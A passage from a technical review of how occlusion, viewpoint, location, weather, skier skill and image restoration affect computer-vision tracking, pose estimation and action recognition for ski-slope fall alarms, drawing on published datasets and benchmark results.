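Objects between the camera and the skier cause larger errors. A bump 70 centimetres high can hide a skier's lower legs from a camera further down the hill. The skier's visible height then shrinks from 1.7 metres to about one metre, much as if the skier had sunk to the ground. In a mogul field this happens at every trough, so the false signal repeats in time with the turns.

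A tree trunk 40 centimetres wide and 10 metres from the camera hides a strip two metres wide at a distance of 50 metres. A skier crossing that strip at 10 metres a second loses each joint for five frames at 25 frames per second. The tracker may also treat the skier who comes out on the other side as a new person, which splits the movement in two. A ramp can hide a skier completely, and if the skier falls behind it, the only evidence may be that nobody reappears. These are predictions from geometry, but He and colleagues also found in video question answering tests that blocked views were more harmful than bad weather.

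### Tests with new camera angles and missing scenery

Sarkar and colleagues compared seven ways of pretraining the same video transformer, six of them without action labels. To test recognition without the usual setting, they trained the networks on ordinary clips of ten actions and tested them on the same actions mimed. Accuracy was 93 to 95% on ordinary clips and 35 to 41% on mimes. With 50 actions, it was 78 to 82% on ordinary clips and 19 to 26% on mimes. The best network on the 50 mimed actions had been pretrained to fill in hidden patches of video, which seems to teach a network more about change over time.

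To test the effect of changes in viewpoint, Sarkar and colleagues trained networks on third-person video and tested them on other kinds. The networks scored 24 to 29 on low-resolution surveillance footage, compared with 43 to 49 on familiar footage. On computer game scenes filmed from above, they scored 44 to 63, again compared with 76 to 80 on familiar footage. The networks that did best on the game footage had learned to match two crops of the same video and distinguish them from crops of other videos.

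The surveillance result comes closest to the conditions of a lift-tower camera, since both the camera angle and the small size of the people differ from web video. For the same reason, it can't show how much of the loss comes from the angle alone. The familiar and unfamiliar clips also come from different collections, which may differ in how actions were chosen and labeled.

An indoor study gives a cleaner comparison because its cameras filmed the same events. Kaviani, Yarici and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Multimodal Data for Daily Activity Understanding*, recorded 50 people in ten kitchens, living rooms and offices for a dataset called DARai. A convolutional network trained on one camera reached 89% on that view and 15% on the other. Trained on the second camera, it reached 72% on that view and 5% on the first. Both drops are about twice the 36-point drop from training on a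 single viewpoint in the fog-machine experiments.

Depth cameras showed a similar drop. Kaviani and colleagues attribute it to occlusion, because a person or object fully visible to one camera may be hidden from the other. Fixed cameras may have made the drop larger. If cooking always happens on the left of the picture, a network can learn the stove's position instead of the cook's movement. *Robustness of Vision-Based Human Activity Recognition under Naturalistic Distribution Shifts* uses the same recordings to test changes of room, body position and view.

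### Tests in new places

The best outdoor evidence comes from *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025), for which Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues collected 5,070 videos of wild chimpanzees from 389 fixed camera locations in six African countries. Each video is paired with one from the same camera that shows no animal, in most cases filmed within an hour. Using real empty footage avoids the artefacts left when software cuts the animal out.

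A 3D convolutional network scored a mean average precision of 49.3 out of 100 when the training and test videos shared camera locations, but only 30.9 when the test locations were new. The transformer MViT-V2 dropped from 51.5 to 35.3. Brookes and colleagues kept the mix of behaviours roughly equal in the two tests, so a change in that mix probably didn't cause the drops.

A convolutional network trained only on empty videos, each labelled with the behaviour in its paired chimpanzee video, still scored 31.7 on videos of chimpanzees at familiar locations. Predictions based only on the frequency of each behaviour scored 14.7. A termite mound suggests feeding, and a path suggests travel. Ski terrain is informative in the same way, since a skier at a ramp is probably about to jump. The cue fails when the skier stops at the ramp or falls on the way to it.

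Fixed cameras also record a lot of empty ground. Brookes and colleagues added empty frames to the training videos until the average clip was about half empty. MViT-V2 then lost 6.4 points of average precision at new locations but only 0.4 at familiar ones. A skier may cross the camera's view in two seconds, so a resort that trains its recognizer on ten-second clips labeled "fall" would be training it mostly on empty snow.

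A new place often brings a new activity too. In *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?*, Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues (2023) separate these changes using ARGO1M, a collection of about 1.05 million first-person clips. It covers 60 actions, such as "cut", in 10 kinds of activity and 13 locations. For each of ten tests, they removed every training clip that shared the activity or the location of the test clips.

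Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 21.8%, compared with 10.8% for guessing. For sport in Colombia, the figures were 19.0% and 8.4%. Plizzari and colleagues then put some of the missing clips back into the training data. For shopping in India, clips of other activities in India helped, but clips of shopping elsewhere didn't. The opposite was true for arts and crafts in Italy, where clips of crafts from other countries recovered 40% of the loss. A resort can't assume that footage from its own slopes will always be more useful than footage of the same sport elsewhere.

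The low scores on ARGO1M are partly due to its labels. In *Ego4OOD*, Vaseqi and Clark (2026) show a clip labelled "bring" in which the person lowers an iron, although "lower" is also one of the classes. Their benchmark has 20,096 first-person clips from eight locations, sorted into nine broader categories such as gardening and food preparation. In each test, they trained a small network on seven locations and tested it on the eighth. It averaged 54.0%, ranging from 36.2% in an American company's office to 77.7% in Japan.

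Vaseqi and Clark also calculated how far each location's visual features lie from those of the others. The three most distant locations had the three lowest accuracies. The other five have nearly equal distances, but their accuracy ranges from 52% to 78%, so the measure can identify a very unusual site but can't rank similar ones. Their benchmark has no test at familiar locations, which would show how much accuracy a model loses at new ones. Its broad categories may also let a model with scene bias score well, since a garden looks different from a kitchen whatever the person is doing.

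### From kitchens and forests to ski slopes

These effects should run in the same direction outdoors, but their sizes may differ. Kitchens are full of objects that reveal the activity, while a piste has fewer landmarks for a network to memorize, so moving to a new piste might reduce accuracy less than moving to a new kitchen. But the same piste can be smooth in the morning, rutted by noon and half grass in April. The ground can therefore become unfamiliar to a recognizer without any change of location, and none of these tests measures that.

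First-person results apply best to helmet cameras, which record the skier's hands and ski tips but little of the rest of the body, and show the slope as a tilted, shaking horizon. The findings about foreshortened bodies and hidden legs matter for a camera on a lift tower, but first-person datasets provide no evidence on these problems.

No public dataset of human action video appears to both label the terrain, such as its gradient, bumps or surface, and report accuracy for each type. The chimpanzee dataset comes closest, recording whether each camera stood in forest, marsh or savannah and what type of location it covered, but Brookes and colleagues give no separate scores for these groups. Resorts with fixed cameras could collect terrain labels with little effort. The gradient, trees and camera angle stay the same from clip to clip, so one note per camera would cover all its clips, and only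 the state of the snow would need a daily entry.

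## What tests on snow-sport footage show

SkiTB, a large public dataset of skiing videos, records the weather and course for each video. Its labels mark the skier's position but not the action, so it can test only the stage of a recognizer that locates the skier. Dunnhofer, Sordi and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking Skiers from the Top to the Bottom*, collected 300 broadcast videos, 100 each of alpine skiing, ski jumping and freestyle skiing. Each video follows one athlete down the whole course, through seven camera views on average. The team drew a box around the skier and skis in all 352,978 frames and marked the frames in which something hid more than about half of the skier. The videos show 196 athletes on 161 courses in 24 countries.

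The team gave each video one of ten weather labels based on what they could see, and checked the label against the official race results. They merged the ten labels into three groups of 191 sunny, 66 cloudy and 43 "harsh" videos. The harsh group includes both snowfall and rain, so its score doesn't measure the effect of snow alone. The dataset also has three training-test splits, which hold out later races, new athletes or new courses.

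### Tracking in sun, cloud and harsh weather

A tracker is given a box around the skier in the first frame and has to find the same skier in every later frame. Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2024), in *Visual tracking in camera-switching outdoor sport videos*, tested 19 trackers on 120 SkiTB videos. They scored each tracker from 0 to 1 with an F-score, which combines the accuracy of its high-confidence boxes with the share of the run it covers.

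The best general-purpose tracker, STARK, scored 0.584. Further training on SkiTB raised its score to 0.818. The team's own version, STARK-SKI, reached 0.835 by running two copies of the trained tracker. One copy searches closely around the skier's last position, and the other searches a wider area when the first has low confidence.

Weather mattered far less than this extra training. Dunnhofer and Micheloni plot the scores by weather without giving the numbers, and describe the three groups as roughly equal, with slightly higher scores in harsh weather. They suggest that strong shadows on sunny days and flat light on cloudy ones make the task slightly harder than falling snow does.

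That small advantage could easily be due to chance. The test set has 80 sunny videos, 26 cloudy and only 14 harsh. STARK-SKI scores 0.896 on ski jumping but 0.742 on freestyle, so if two of the 14 harsh videos showed jumping instead of freestyle, the group's average would rise by about 0.02.

The harsh videos also show bad weather in relatively manageable conditions. Organizers postpone races when athletes can't see the course, and camera operators zoom in to keep the skier large. Dunnhofer and Micheloni add that the lenses were clear of snow, rain and fog, whereas a camera on a lift tower has no operator to wipe its lens.

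Tracking is also easier than recognizing an action, because a tracker can work from an outline, which stays visible in fog after the detail inside it is lost. A fall alarm needs that detail, so a good tracking score in bad weather is weak evidence that the alarm would work in those conditions.

Small size, complete occlusion and fast movement all hurt the trackers more than weather did. In the paper, a skier is small when the box around them covers fewer than 1,000 pixels. The skier in the earlier example was 43 pixels tall at 200 metres, and a box 21 pixels wide would cover about 900 pixels, so skiers filmed by a camera watching a long slope would often count as small. Complete occlusions in SkiTB, such as a freestyle skier passing behind a ramp, last 15 frames on average, about three times as long as the tree trunk hid each joint in the earlier example.

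The trackers handled changes in the light on the skier better, for example when the skier crossed a shadow. Shadow edges therefore seem to be a minor problem for finding a skier, at least in broadcast footage. This result does not cover the false movement that shadows may create for a classifier.

Average scores also don't show short gaps in tracking. STARK-SKI followed the skier without a wrong frame for only about the first 40% of a run. When allowed up to a second to find the skier again, it covered more than 80%. A one-second gap hardly matters in a race replay, but a fall can happen entirely within it.

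### New courses, new athletes and new disciplines

The table shows how the trained version of STARK did with each way of dividing the videos.

| Test videos | Alpine | Ski jumping | Freestyle | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later races | 0.853 | 0.880 | 0.721 | 0.818 |
| New athletes | 0.854 | 0.890 | 0.682 | 0.809 |
| New courses | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.808 | 0.862 |

*F-scores reported by Dunnhofer and Micheloni.*

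The tracker did best on new courses, but probably not because they were new. Each row of the table uses different test videos, and some sets may be easier than others. The table also has no test on familiar courses only. In the first row, 24 of the 61 test courses also appear in the training videos.

Even so, new courses clearly did not harm the tracker much, whereas the chimpanzee recognizers lost a third of their precision at new camera locations. A likely reason is that the tracker is shown which skier to follow, so it gains little from memorizing the background.

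Within a discipline, new athletes were the hardest to track, mainly in freestyle. Dunnhofer and Micheloni conclude that the trained trackers depend on the look of the suits and equipment and on how the athletes move. Changing discipline lowered scores much more. The tracker scored 0.669 on alpine skiing when trained only on ski jumping, compared with 0.859 when trained only on alpine skiing. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training material, since the jumping videos are much shorter.

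### From a lost skier to a wrong label

In a staged system, a tracker error affects every later step. The scores above come from tests in which a person drew the first box, but nobody does this for an automatic camera. When a detector drew it instead, STARK-SKI's score fell only from 0.835 to 0.821. In freestyle it fell from 0.742 to 0.696, probably because several athletes sometimes race together and the detector picked the wrong one. The later steps may then correctly label the wrong skier's action. There are far more chances for this mistake on a crowded piste than in a race.

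Even when the tracker follows the right skier, its box can be in the wrong place. Before estimating the pose, the team enlarged each box by 20%, so a box 100 pixels tall gained 10 pixels above and 10 below. If the tracker places that box 25 pixels too high, the bottom 15 pixels of the skier, including the skis and much of the lower legs, fall outside the crop. The pose estimator normally has to put the ankles inside the crop, which shortens the legs in the skeleton. A classifier could mistake this for a deep crouch or the start of a fall.

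Dunnhofer and colleagues ran the pose estimator AlphaPose on crops from four trackers and on crops made from the hand-labelled joints. They counted a joint or ski point as correct if it was off by no more than half the distance between head and neck, perhaps 10 centimetres on an adult.

| Source of the crop | Alpine skiing | Ski jumping |
|---|---|---|
| STARK, general training | 57.3 | 51.6 |
| YOLO-SORT | 68.5 | 59.8 |
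| STARK, trained on SkiTB | 69.4 | 57.4 |
| STARK-SKI | 68.6 | 59.6 |
| Hand-labelled joints | 68.2 | 57.1 |

*Share of points placed correctly, in per cent. YOLO-SORT detects skiers in each frame and links the boxes.*

Training the tracker on ski footage raised pose accuracy by about 11 points in alpine skiing and 6 to 8 in jumping. After that, better boxes made no difference, and crops made from the hand-labelled joints did no better than the trackers' crops. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the tests use only 150 alpine frames and 118 jumping frames. Once the tracker is reasonably good, the pose estimator is the main source of error. Even with a correct crop, AlphaPose misplaced about a third of the keypoints in alpine skiing and over 40% in jumping.

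Equipment is harder to track than the body. In alpine footage, STARK scored 0.759 when it tracked only the body and 0.512 when it tracked only the skis. An alarm based on detecting a lost ski would therefore rely on less accurate tracking than one based on the skier's body.

### Data for testing skier poses

The collections of skier poses are too small, and too sparsely labelled, to show how pose errors change with the weather.

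| Dataset | Made for | Labelled frames | Athletes | Places | Weather labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimovie | Detection | 2,718 | Not labelled | 6 | No |
| Ski2DPose | 2D pose | 1,982 | 32 | 5 | No |
| SkiPosePTZ | 3D pose | About 20,000 | 6 | 1 | No |
| YouTube Skijump | 2D pose | 2,867 | 118 | 7 | No |
| SkiTB | Tracking | 352,978 | 196 | 161 | Yes |

*Figures from the comparison by Dunnhofer and colleagues.*

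SkiPosePTZ has the most pose labels, but all of them come from one place, so researchers can't use it to test models on a new slope. SkiTB covers weather and courses much better but has no joint labels. Labelling the joints in a few frames from each SkiTB weather group could fill this gap with fairly little work.

Pose scores from different papers may also measure different things. *Optically Non-Contact Cross-Country Skiing Action Recognition Based on Key-Point Collaborative Estimation* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that its software detected 95% of the joints in a set of ski images. That figure includes joints the software detected but put in the wrong place. The older program OpenPose detected only 77%, yet its average position error was slightly smaller (0.081 against 0.089), possibly because it skipped the hardest joints. The 95% therefore can't be compared with the 69% in the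 AlphaPose test.

### Studies that classify skiing actions

Qi and colleagues also studied the final step, labeling the action. Their system finds a cross-country skier's joints, estimates their depth, and sorts the movement into three techniques: double poling, where both poles push together; the diagonal stride, where the arms and legs alternate; and the downhill technique, where the skier tucks the poles against the body. They filmed six athletes from the Chinese national biathlon team at one resort in Heilongjiang and added indoor recordings of simulated skiing.

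The system labelled 90.5% of 220 movement sequences correctly, even though its estimates of the elbow angle were off by an average of 16 degrees compared with sensors on the athletes' bodies. Poling is rhythmic, and the classifier uses summaries of the movement over time, such as its range and frequency, which can remain useful despite errors in single frames. Without these summaries, its accuracy was 76.8%. A fall is brief and does not repeat, so a fall alarm would probably tolerate pose errors less well.

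Qi and colleagues divided the sequences into five batches and tested on each in turn, without holding out an athlete, a site or a type of weather. With only six athletes, the same people almost certainly appeared in both training and testing. The 90.5% therefore measures accuracy on familiar skiers in familiar places and is not evidence of robustness. The team also trimmed the videos to avoid showing several people at once, and warns that the system can miss athletes whose clothes match the background.

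Liu and Ju used far more footage. Their SnowAction dataset has over 100,000 clips, which they filmed with action cameras and drones at ski training bases in Heilongjiang between 2022 and 2024. Their recognizer extends the detector YOLOv4 with modules that combine information across frames. It identified sliding with 94.5% accuracy. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed actions and false detections, was 93.1% across sliding, turning, jumping and stopping.

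The weather test used 2,000 sunny clips, 1,800 cloudy and 1,500 snowy. The paper reports 88.9% accuracy in snow, 3.1 points below normal conditions. But it also gives 88.9% as the accuracy with a distracting background, so it's unclear which condition the figure describes.

The larger problem is that the paper describes the data split in three different ways. One passage gives a split of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Another describes five random parts, each used once for testing. A third describes training on the full dataset and using the 5,300 weather clips for validation and testing. If the third is accurate, the recognizer was tested on clips it had been trained on.

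Even the random split would put clips of the same athletes, slopes and afternoons in both the training and test sets. Both sets would also include snowy clips, so the test can't show how well the recognizer works in snow if it hasn't trained on any. At best, it suggests that snow reduces accuracy only slightly once the training data contains many snowy clips from the same hills.

Liu and Ju also report an F1 score of 90.0% on a separate set of skiing scenes. This could have been the paper's best evidence, but they don't say how many clips the set has or where they came from. They say accuracy falls considerably under severe occlusion or disturbed light, but give no figure for real footage. In a test on artificially degraded footage, accuracy fell by 8 to 10% with noise, darkening and boxes covering 20% of the picture, more than it fell with snowfall. That agrees with the other evidence that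 blocked views do more harm than weather, although the doubts about the split apply here too.

SnowAction isn't public, so other researchers can't repeat the tests with a stricter split. The paper suggests the system could detect falls for resort safety but gives no score for falls.

*Application of LSTM-CNN in skiing action recognition under artificial intelligence technology* (*Scientific Reports*, March 2026) also aims to recognize skiing actions in complex scenes. An LSTM-CNN pairs a convolutional network with an LSTM, which carries information forward through time. In Liu and Ju's tests, a model of the same general type reached 83.5% on SnowAction, behind a 3D convolutional network at 85.1% and a transformer at 86.8%. A high score in complex scenes is evidence of robustness only if the test clips come from resorts or weather missing from the model's training data.

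### When the skiers change

Body-worn sensors measure movement rather than light, so glare, fog and shadow can't affect them. If a recognizer that uses these sensors fails on a real slope, something else must be the cause.

*Negative Results in IMU-based Skiing Style Recognition* describes a model meant to recognize skiing styles from an IMU, a small sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The model had matched the best results on standard datasets of everyday activities and done well on one skiing dataset, but it failed to generalize to real recreational alpine skiing. The paper attributes the failure to the skiers' skill.

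The network's internal representation places similar movements close together, and beginners' movements occupied a separate region from those of experienced skiers. The paper measures this gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance by which one group's points would have to move to match the other's. That distance rose from 5.39 for the most basic technique to 41.85 for the most advanced. The gap doesn't prove that skill caused every error, but skill is a plausible explanation because a beginner and an expert can perform the same technique with quite different movements.

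Smaller sensor studies also point to differences between skiers. *Identifying cross country skiing techniques using power meters in ski poles* (2019) used 1,671 pole strokes from three skiers, and accuracy dropped when the training data did not include the test skier. With only three skiers, one unusual skier could account for the drop.

*A Unified Deep-Learning Model for Classifying the Cross-Country Skiing Techniques* reports 87.2% accuracy on a flat course and 95.1% on a natural one, with five gyroscopes on each skier. Uneven ground evidently didn't prevent good recognition. The higher accuracy on the natural course can't be attributed to the terrain, though, because skiers choose their technique to suit the slope, and the mix of techniques may have differed between the two courses.

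*Democratizing Ski Safety* (2026), which finds turns with a smartphone's motion sensors, reports an average of 89.8% and also breaks its results down by the skiers' skill and style. One of the networks it tested for comparison reached about 88% on carved and skidded turns but 79% on quick ones. Video studies could easily report their results the same way.

The video collections contain mostly trained skiers. SkiTB shows professionals, Qi and colleagues filmed a national team, and Liu and Ju filmed at training bases. But a resort's cameras will mostly record amateurs, including beginners whose ordinary turns may look like the start of a fall. Weather can also change who is on the slope. If a fall alarm does worse on a foggy weekday than on a sunny weekend, the difference may come partly from the skiers, and a resort would need to record their skill level to find out.

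### Cameras in use

Operators of slope, lift and judging cameras, including those at the 2026 Winter Olympics, appear to have published no accuracy figures for their systems. Researchers have built a dataset, *vAQA-SS*, to train software to score style-based skiing as human experts would.

The SkiTB tests give some idea of whether the front end could run live. STARK-SKI processed about 22 frames a second, while broadcast video has up to 30, so it fell steadily behind and delivered the last box more than 15 seconds after the athlete had finished. YOLO-SORT almost kept up, but its F-score was 0.740, against 0.835 for STARK-SKI.

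Skipping frames would reduce the tracker's computation with little loss in its score. STARK-SKI scored 0.829 at 20 frames a second and 0.817 at five, and at 20 it could run in real time on the same computer. The classifier would lose more accuracy at five frames a second, because a one-second fall would fill only five frames. A resort could run the tracker on some frames, fill in the missing boxes from neighbouring frames, and give the classifier every frame.

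## Changing the camera or cleaning the image first

A resort can improve the picture before it reaches the recognizer by changing how the camera records or by using software to clean the recorded frames. Changing how the camera records can save detail that would otherwise be lost, while cleaning can only use the detail the camera kept.

### Exposing for the skier

A system with a detector could send the skier's position to the camera, which would then set the exposure from the light there instead of averaging the whole frame. In the earlier example, this raises a sunlit dark jacket from level 26 to 118 and widens the brightness range across its folds from 7 levels to 22.

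The measurement has to cover only the skier's pixels, not the whole box around them. If half the box is snow, the jacket reaches only level 39. The method also clips the snow and fails when the detector can't find the dark figure. It can't suit two skiers if one is in the sun and the other in deep shade. Each new skier could also trigger an exposure jump, so the camera should hold its setting until the skier has left the frame.

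A simpler method, which needs no detector, is to measure a fixed patch of sunlit piste and set the exposure so that the patch records just below white, at about level 237. The jacket then records at level 63 and its folds span 13 levels. This suits a camera on a lift tower, which always has the same piste in view, but the patch must stay out of tree shadows.

### High-dynamic-range capture

High-dynamic-range (HDR) capture combines two or more exposures, using the shorter ones for bright areas and the longer ones for dark areas. In the example with tree shade, the exposure that suits sunlit snow records the shaded jacket at level 18, with folds that span about five levels. A second exposure eight times as long records the jacket at 63, with folds that span 13 levels, while the first preserves the snow.

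The two exposures happen at different moments, so a moving body can appear twice, an error called ghosting. The skier who crosses the picture at 10 metres a second, 50 metres away, moves one pixel per millisecond. If the exposures are 10 milliseconds apart, the two copies are 10 pixels apart, about the width of a forearm at that distance. A pose estimator could place the elbow on either copy. Ghosting would be worst during a fall, when limbs move fastest.

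Merging software can avoid ghosts by using only one exposure wherever something moves, but a moving skier then loses the extra range. Sensors that read a single exposure at two levels of amplification avoid the problem and would suit a ski slope better. The software also has to compress the combined range into the 256 levels of ordinary video. If it chooses the compression separately for each frame, the brightness can flicker.

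### Polarising filters

Light that reflects off smooth ice or water at certain angles is polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. A polarising filter can block this light and remove the glint. On flat ice, the filter works best when the camera points about 37 degrees below the horizontal.

Loose snow scatters light many times among its crystals, which leaves the light almost unpolarised. A polarising filter therefore darkens the snow and the skier about equally, and the snow stays 17 times as bright as the jacket. The filter also blocks at least half of the unpolarised light, so a skier in the shade needs a longer exposure and may blur. A fixed filter could help on an icy run at one time of day, but its best orientation changes as the sun moves. Turning the camera away from a low sun would reduce stray light more than the filter would. These expectations, like the advice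 on exposure and HDR, come from optics, not from recognition tests on slopes.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because of their temperature, so sunlight on snow can't overexpose the image the way it does with an ordinary camera. Thermal cameras help less in thick fog, because the droplets are about as large as the wavelengths these cameras use. Ski clothing is also an obstacle, because the outside of a well-insulated jacket stays close to air temperature.

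In *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI*, Hu and Chen (2026) tested seven vision-language models on 865 thermal clips of 62 actions. The models chose from 20 possible actions for each clip, so random guessing would score 5%. Given five frames a second, a small Qwen model scored 42.9% and a larger one scored 52.3%. In a smaller test, cropping the picture around the person raised both models' scores by 2.7 points.

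The models often recognized large body movements but missed small ones such as coughing. They also labelled some clips of staggering as walking or turning, which is more worrying for a fall alarm. None of the models had trained on these clips, so a recognizer trained on thermal video might do much better. Hu and Chen's work is aimed at home robots and provides no evidence about people in thick clothing on snow.

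### Event cameras

Each pixel of an event camera sends a signal, called an event, whenever its brightness changes by more than a set proportion, so no single exposure has to suit the whole picture. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (Muglikar, Messikommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical threshold of around 15% and a brightness range of more than 120 decibels, or about 20 stops. The sunlit snow and shaded jacket in the earlier example are seven stops apart.

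Fog still removes information. In the earlier fog example, the jacket's folds differ in brightness by 50% in clear air but by less than 1% at 50 metres, far below the threshold. The snow is still 28% brighter than the jacket at that distance, so the skier's outline triggers events. At 100 metres the difference falls to 5% and the outline disappears too. White clothing against snow may also trigger few events, and a fallen skier who lies still triggers none.

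Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Activity Recognition using RGB-Event based Sensors*, recorded 107,646 clips of 300 everyday actions, indoors and outdoors, with a camera that produces both ordinary frames and events. Their recognizer scored 49.2% with the frames, 51.2% with the events and 53.2% with both. The advantage of events is small, and the frames were only 346 by 260 pixels, so a good ordinary camera might have done better than the events. The scores also combine strong, medium and low light, and 60% of the clips of each action show low light, so they are weak evidence about glare.

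Chen and colleagues recorded clips in low light with a shaking event camera, including some outdoor scenes. Their recognizer scored 87.6% on the raw events and 91.5% after software corrected for the shaking using motion-sensor readings. This correction could help on a lift tower that sways in the wind. But the team discarded clips in which too much light had saturated the sensor, so the test doesn't measure how well the camera works in glare. A newer collection of event-camera actions, *Cooking beyond Frames* (2026), comes from 13 kitchens.

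### Simulated events from ski broadcasts

The most relevant test for skiing is eSkiTB, for which Vinod and colleagues converted the 300 SkiTB broadcast videos into simulated events. They trained an event-based tracker, SDTrack, on 240 of the videos and tested it on 30. They scored it by mean overlap, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area both cover.

| Tracker | Input | All 30 videos | Nine cluttered videos |
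|---|---|---|---|
| STARK, general training | Ordinary video | 0.512 | 0.485 |
| SDTrack, trained on eSkiTB | Simulated events | 0.711 | 0.685 |
| STARK, trained on SkiTB | Ordinary video | 0.795 | Not given |
| STARK-SKI | Ordinary video | 0.829 | 0.833 |

*Mean overlap, from 0 to 1.*

In cluttered scenes, where scoreboards and banners can distract a tracker, the ski-trained STARK-SKI, which uses ordinary video, beat the event tracker SDTrack by about 15 points. Vinod and colleagues emphasize SDTrack's 20-point lead over ordinary video in these scenes, but that lead is over a version of STARK with no training on skiing. SDTrack won in ski jumping by about six points but lost in alpine and freestyle skiing. Vinod and colleagues attribute its poor freestyle result to its coarse grid of 128 by 128 cells.

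Part of the benefit of event data in cluttered scenes wouldn't carry over to a resort. A scoreboard drawn onto a broadcast never moves, so it produces no events and disappears from the input, but a resort's own camera has no scoreboard to remove.

The results also can't show that event cameras resist glare, although Vinod and colleagues claim that they handle high dynamic range well, because the events were simulated from broadcast video. If a broadcast camera exposes for a dark jacket, a skier's pale trousers and the snow behind them both clip to white, so the simulator produces no event when the trousers move. A real event camera would register a large change. The simulated events also include any exposure jumps in the broadcast, which a real event camera wouldn't have. A proper test would compare a real event camera with an ordinary one side by side on a sunny slope.

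### How restoration feeds the recognizer

A restoration network takes frames degraded by fog, snow or poor exposure and outputs frames that look as if they were filmed in good conditions. The recognizer then processes the cleaned frames as ordinary video. This suits a resort that already has a fall alarm, because the alarm doesn't have to change.

The simplest way to remove fog is to solve the scattering equation for the clear picture:

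*J* = [*I* − *A*(1 − *t*)] / *t*

The software has to estimate the fog brightness *A* and the transmission *t*. For the dark jacket at 50 metres, *t* is 0.22. Dividing by 0.22 restores the jacket's contrast with the snow, but it also multiplies the sensor grain by about 4.5. Division can't recover the folds, which rounding has already erased.

Small errors in the estimate can also create false movement. If the software correctly estimates *t* as 0.22 in one frame but puts it at 0.25 in the next, the restored jacket changes from level 63 to 101 even though it hasn't moved. This error alone produces a change of 38 levels, just short of the invented fall alarm's threshold of 40. Restoration networks usually learn from examples instead of solving the equation, but one that cleans each frame separately can cause the same kind of flicker.

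Flicker may explain some poor results with dark video. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which most brightening methods failed to improve action recognition. Video methods that keep neighbouring frames consistent often rely on optical flow, which takes a lot of computation.

Restoration networks can also invent detail, because they fill in missing parts with whatever was typical in their training images. If those images mostly showed people standing upright, a network might turn a blurred, buckled leg into a straight one, making the picture look better but removing the evidence of a fall.

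### Defogging before action recognition

Liu and colleagues tested this approach on FogAct, their fog-machine dataset. They ran the clips through defogging software before passing them to OST, the most accurate existing recognizer they had tested on foggy clips.

| Software before OST | Accuracy (%) | Correct label in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 98.9 |
| UCL | 58.0 | 86.9 |
| LDR | 83.3 | 98.6 |
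| PTTD | 85.2 | 98.2 |
| PTTD, further trained on FogAct | 85.4 | 98.8 |

The defogger UCL, which learned without matched pairs of foggy and clear images, lowered accuracy by 25 points, almost as much as fog lowered the accuracy of the recognizer ActionCLIP when it had trained only on clear video. LDR, which handles several kinds of weather, changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, or about one test clip. PTTD raised it by two points, or about 20 clips, and further training on FogAct added almost nothing. None of the defoggers helped OST put the correct label in its top five more often.

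Liu and colleagues blame leftover fog and halos around objects. They also found that defogging barely improved the separation between actions in the recognizer's internal features. Their own recognizer, FogNet, reached 88.7% without defogging.

OST had little to gain from defogging because it had already trained on foggy clips. ActionCLIP gained less than a point from it in a similar test. Most resorts that buy an alarm get one trained only on clear weather. Defogging might help those alarms more, but neither test covers them.

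### Evidence from other tasks

Restoring images has helped some models trained only on clear ones. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) reports that removing haze, rain and snow improved object detection and the labelling of image regions. Its detection test on real photographs covered haze and rain but not snow.

Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SenseWeather* that restoring images can help or hurt object detection, depending on the restorer. They simulated severe weather and darkness at docks, a refinery and an island base, and trained four restorers on the same set of about 10,000 image pairs. They then tested five object detectors without retraining them. One of these, Grounding DINO, scored 42.1 on the clear images and 30.9 on the degraded ones. Three restorers lowered the score on degraded images to between 11.5 and 28.4,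 and only the fourth, built on the image-editing model Qwen-Image-Edit, raised it, to 35.7. The same three also lowered the scores of three other detectors.

Adding depth and infrared images to the Qwen-based restorer's input raised Grounding DINO's score to 41.1, close to its score on clear images. In a separate test, though, images restored with this extra data matched the clear originals less closely, pixel by pixel, than images restored without it. A resort that chose a restorer by such image-quality scores could therefore choose one that helps detection less.

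The extra sensors helped most in fog, where they raised scores by an average of 7.1 points across detection and question answering with two restorers. In snow they made almost no difference (−0.1 points). Ke and colleagues attribute this to their mild simulated snow, which changed the images much less than fog did. All of these tests used still images, so they can't detect flicker.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, found a similarly mixed result in face recognition through turbulent air. Restoring the video first raised the share of genuine matches accepted from 62.6% to 63.5%. But it lowered the share of searches with the right person in the top 20 from 87.2% to 86.5%, and slightly raised the share of people the system missed.

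They then added a small network that lets clean video skip restoration, and trained the restorer together with the face recognizer. All three measures were better than without restoration, though by less than two points each. Skipping would suit a ski resort, where most days are clear and restoring clear footage could only do harm. It also saves computation, since about 70% of the clean footage bypassed the restorer.

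### Snow removal, delay and cost

No published test appears to measure how removing snow from video or correcting overexposed video affects the accuracy of action recognition. On a ski slope, the software has to remove the snow in the air but keep the snow on the ground. *Zero-Shot Video Deraining with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) removes rain by steering a video generator away from the concept of rain. The method worked less well on snow and sometimes altered the scene. The generator hadn't learned to separate snow from forest, so steering it away from snow also steered it away from forest. In ski footage, the same method could alter the slope.

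Muglikar and colleagues combined an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records passing flakes as distinctive streaks. They scored each method, in decibels, on how close its output came to the clean picture. On driving scenes with added snow, their method scored 31.8 and the best image-only method scored 25.1. With a snow machine in front of a printed poster, theirs scored 24.2, behind an image-only method at 25.2, although they judged their own pictures to be better. They also report gains of about 20% over other snow-removal methods in estimating depth and optical flow, tasks closer to what a fall alarm needs.

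This method can't detect flakes in front of a bright background because they trigger no events. That matters less on a ski slope than on a road, because flakes crossing a dark jacket create the most false movement.

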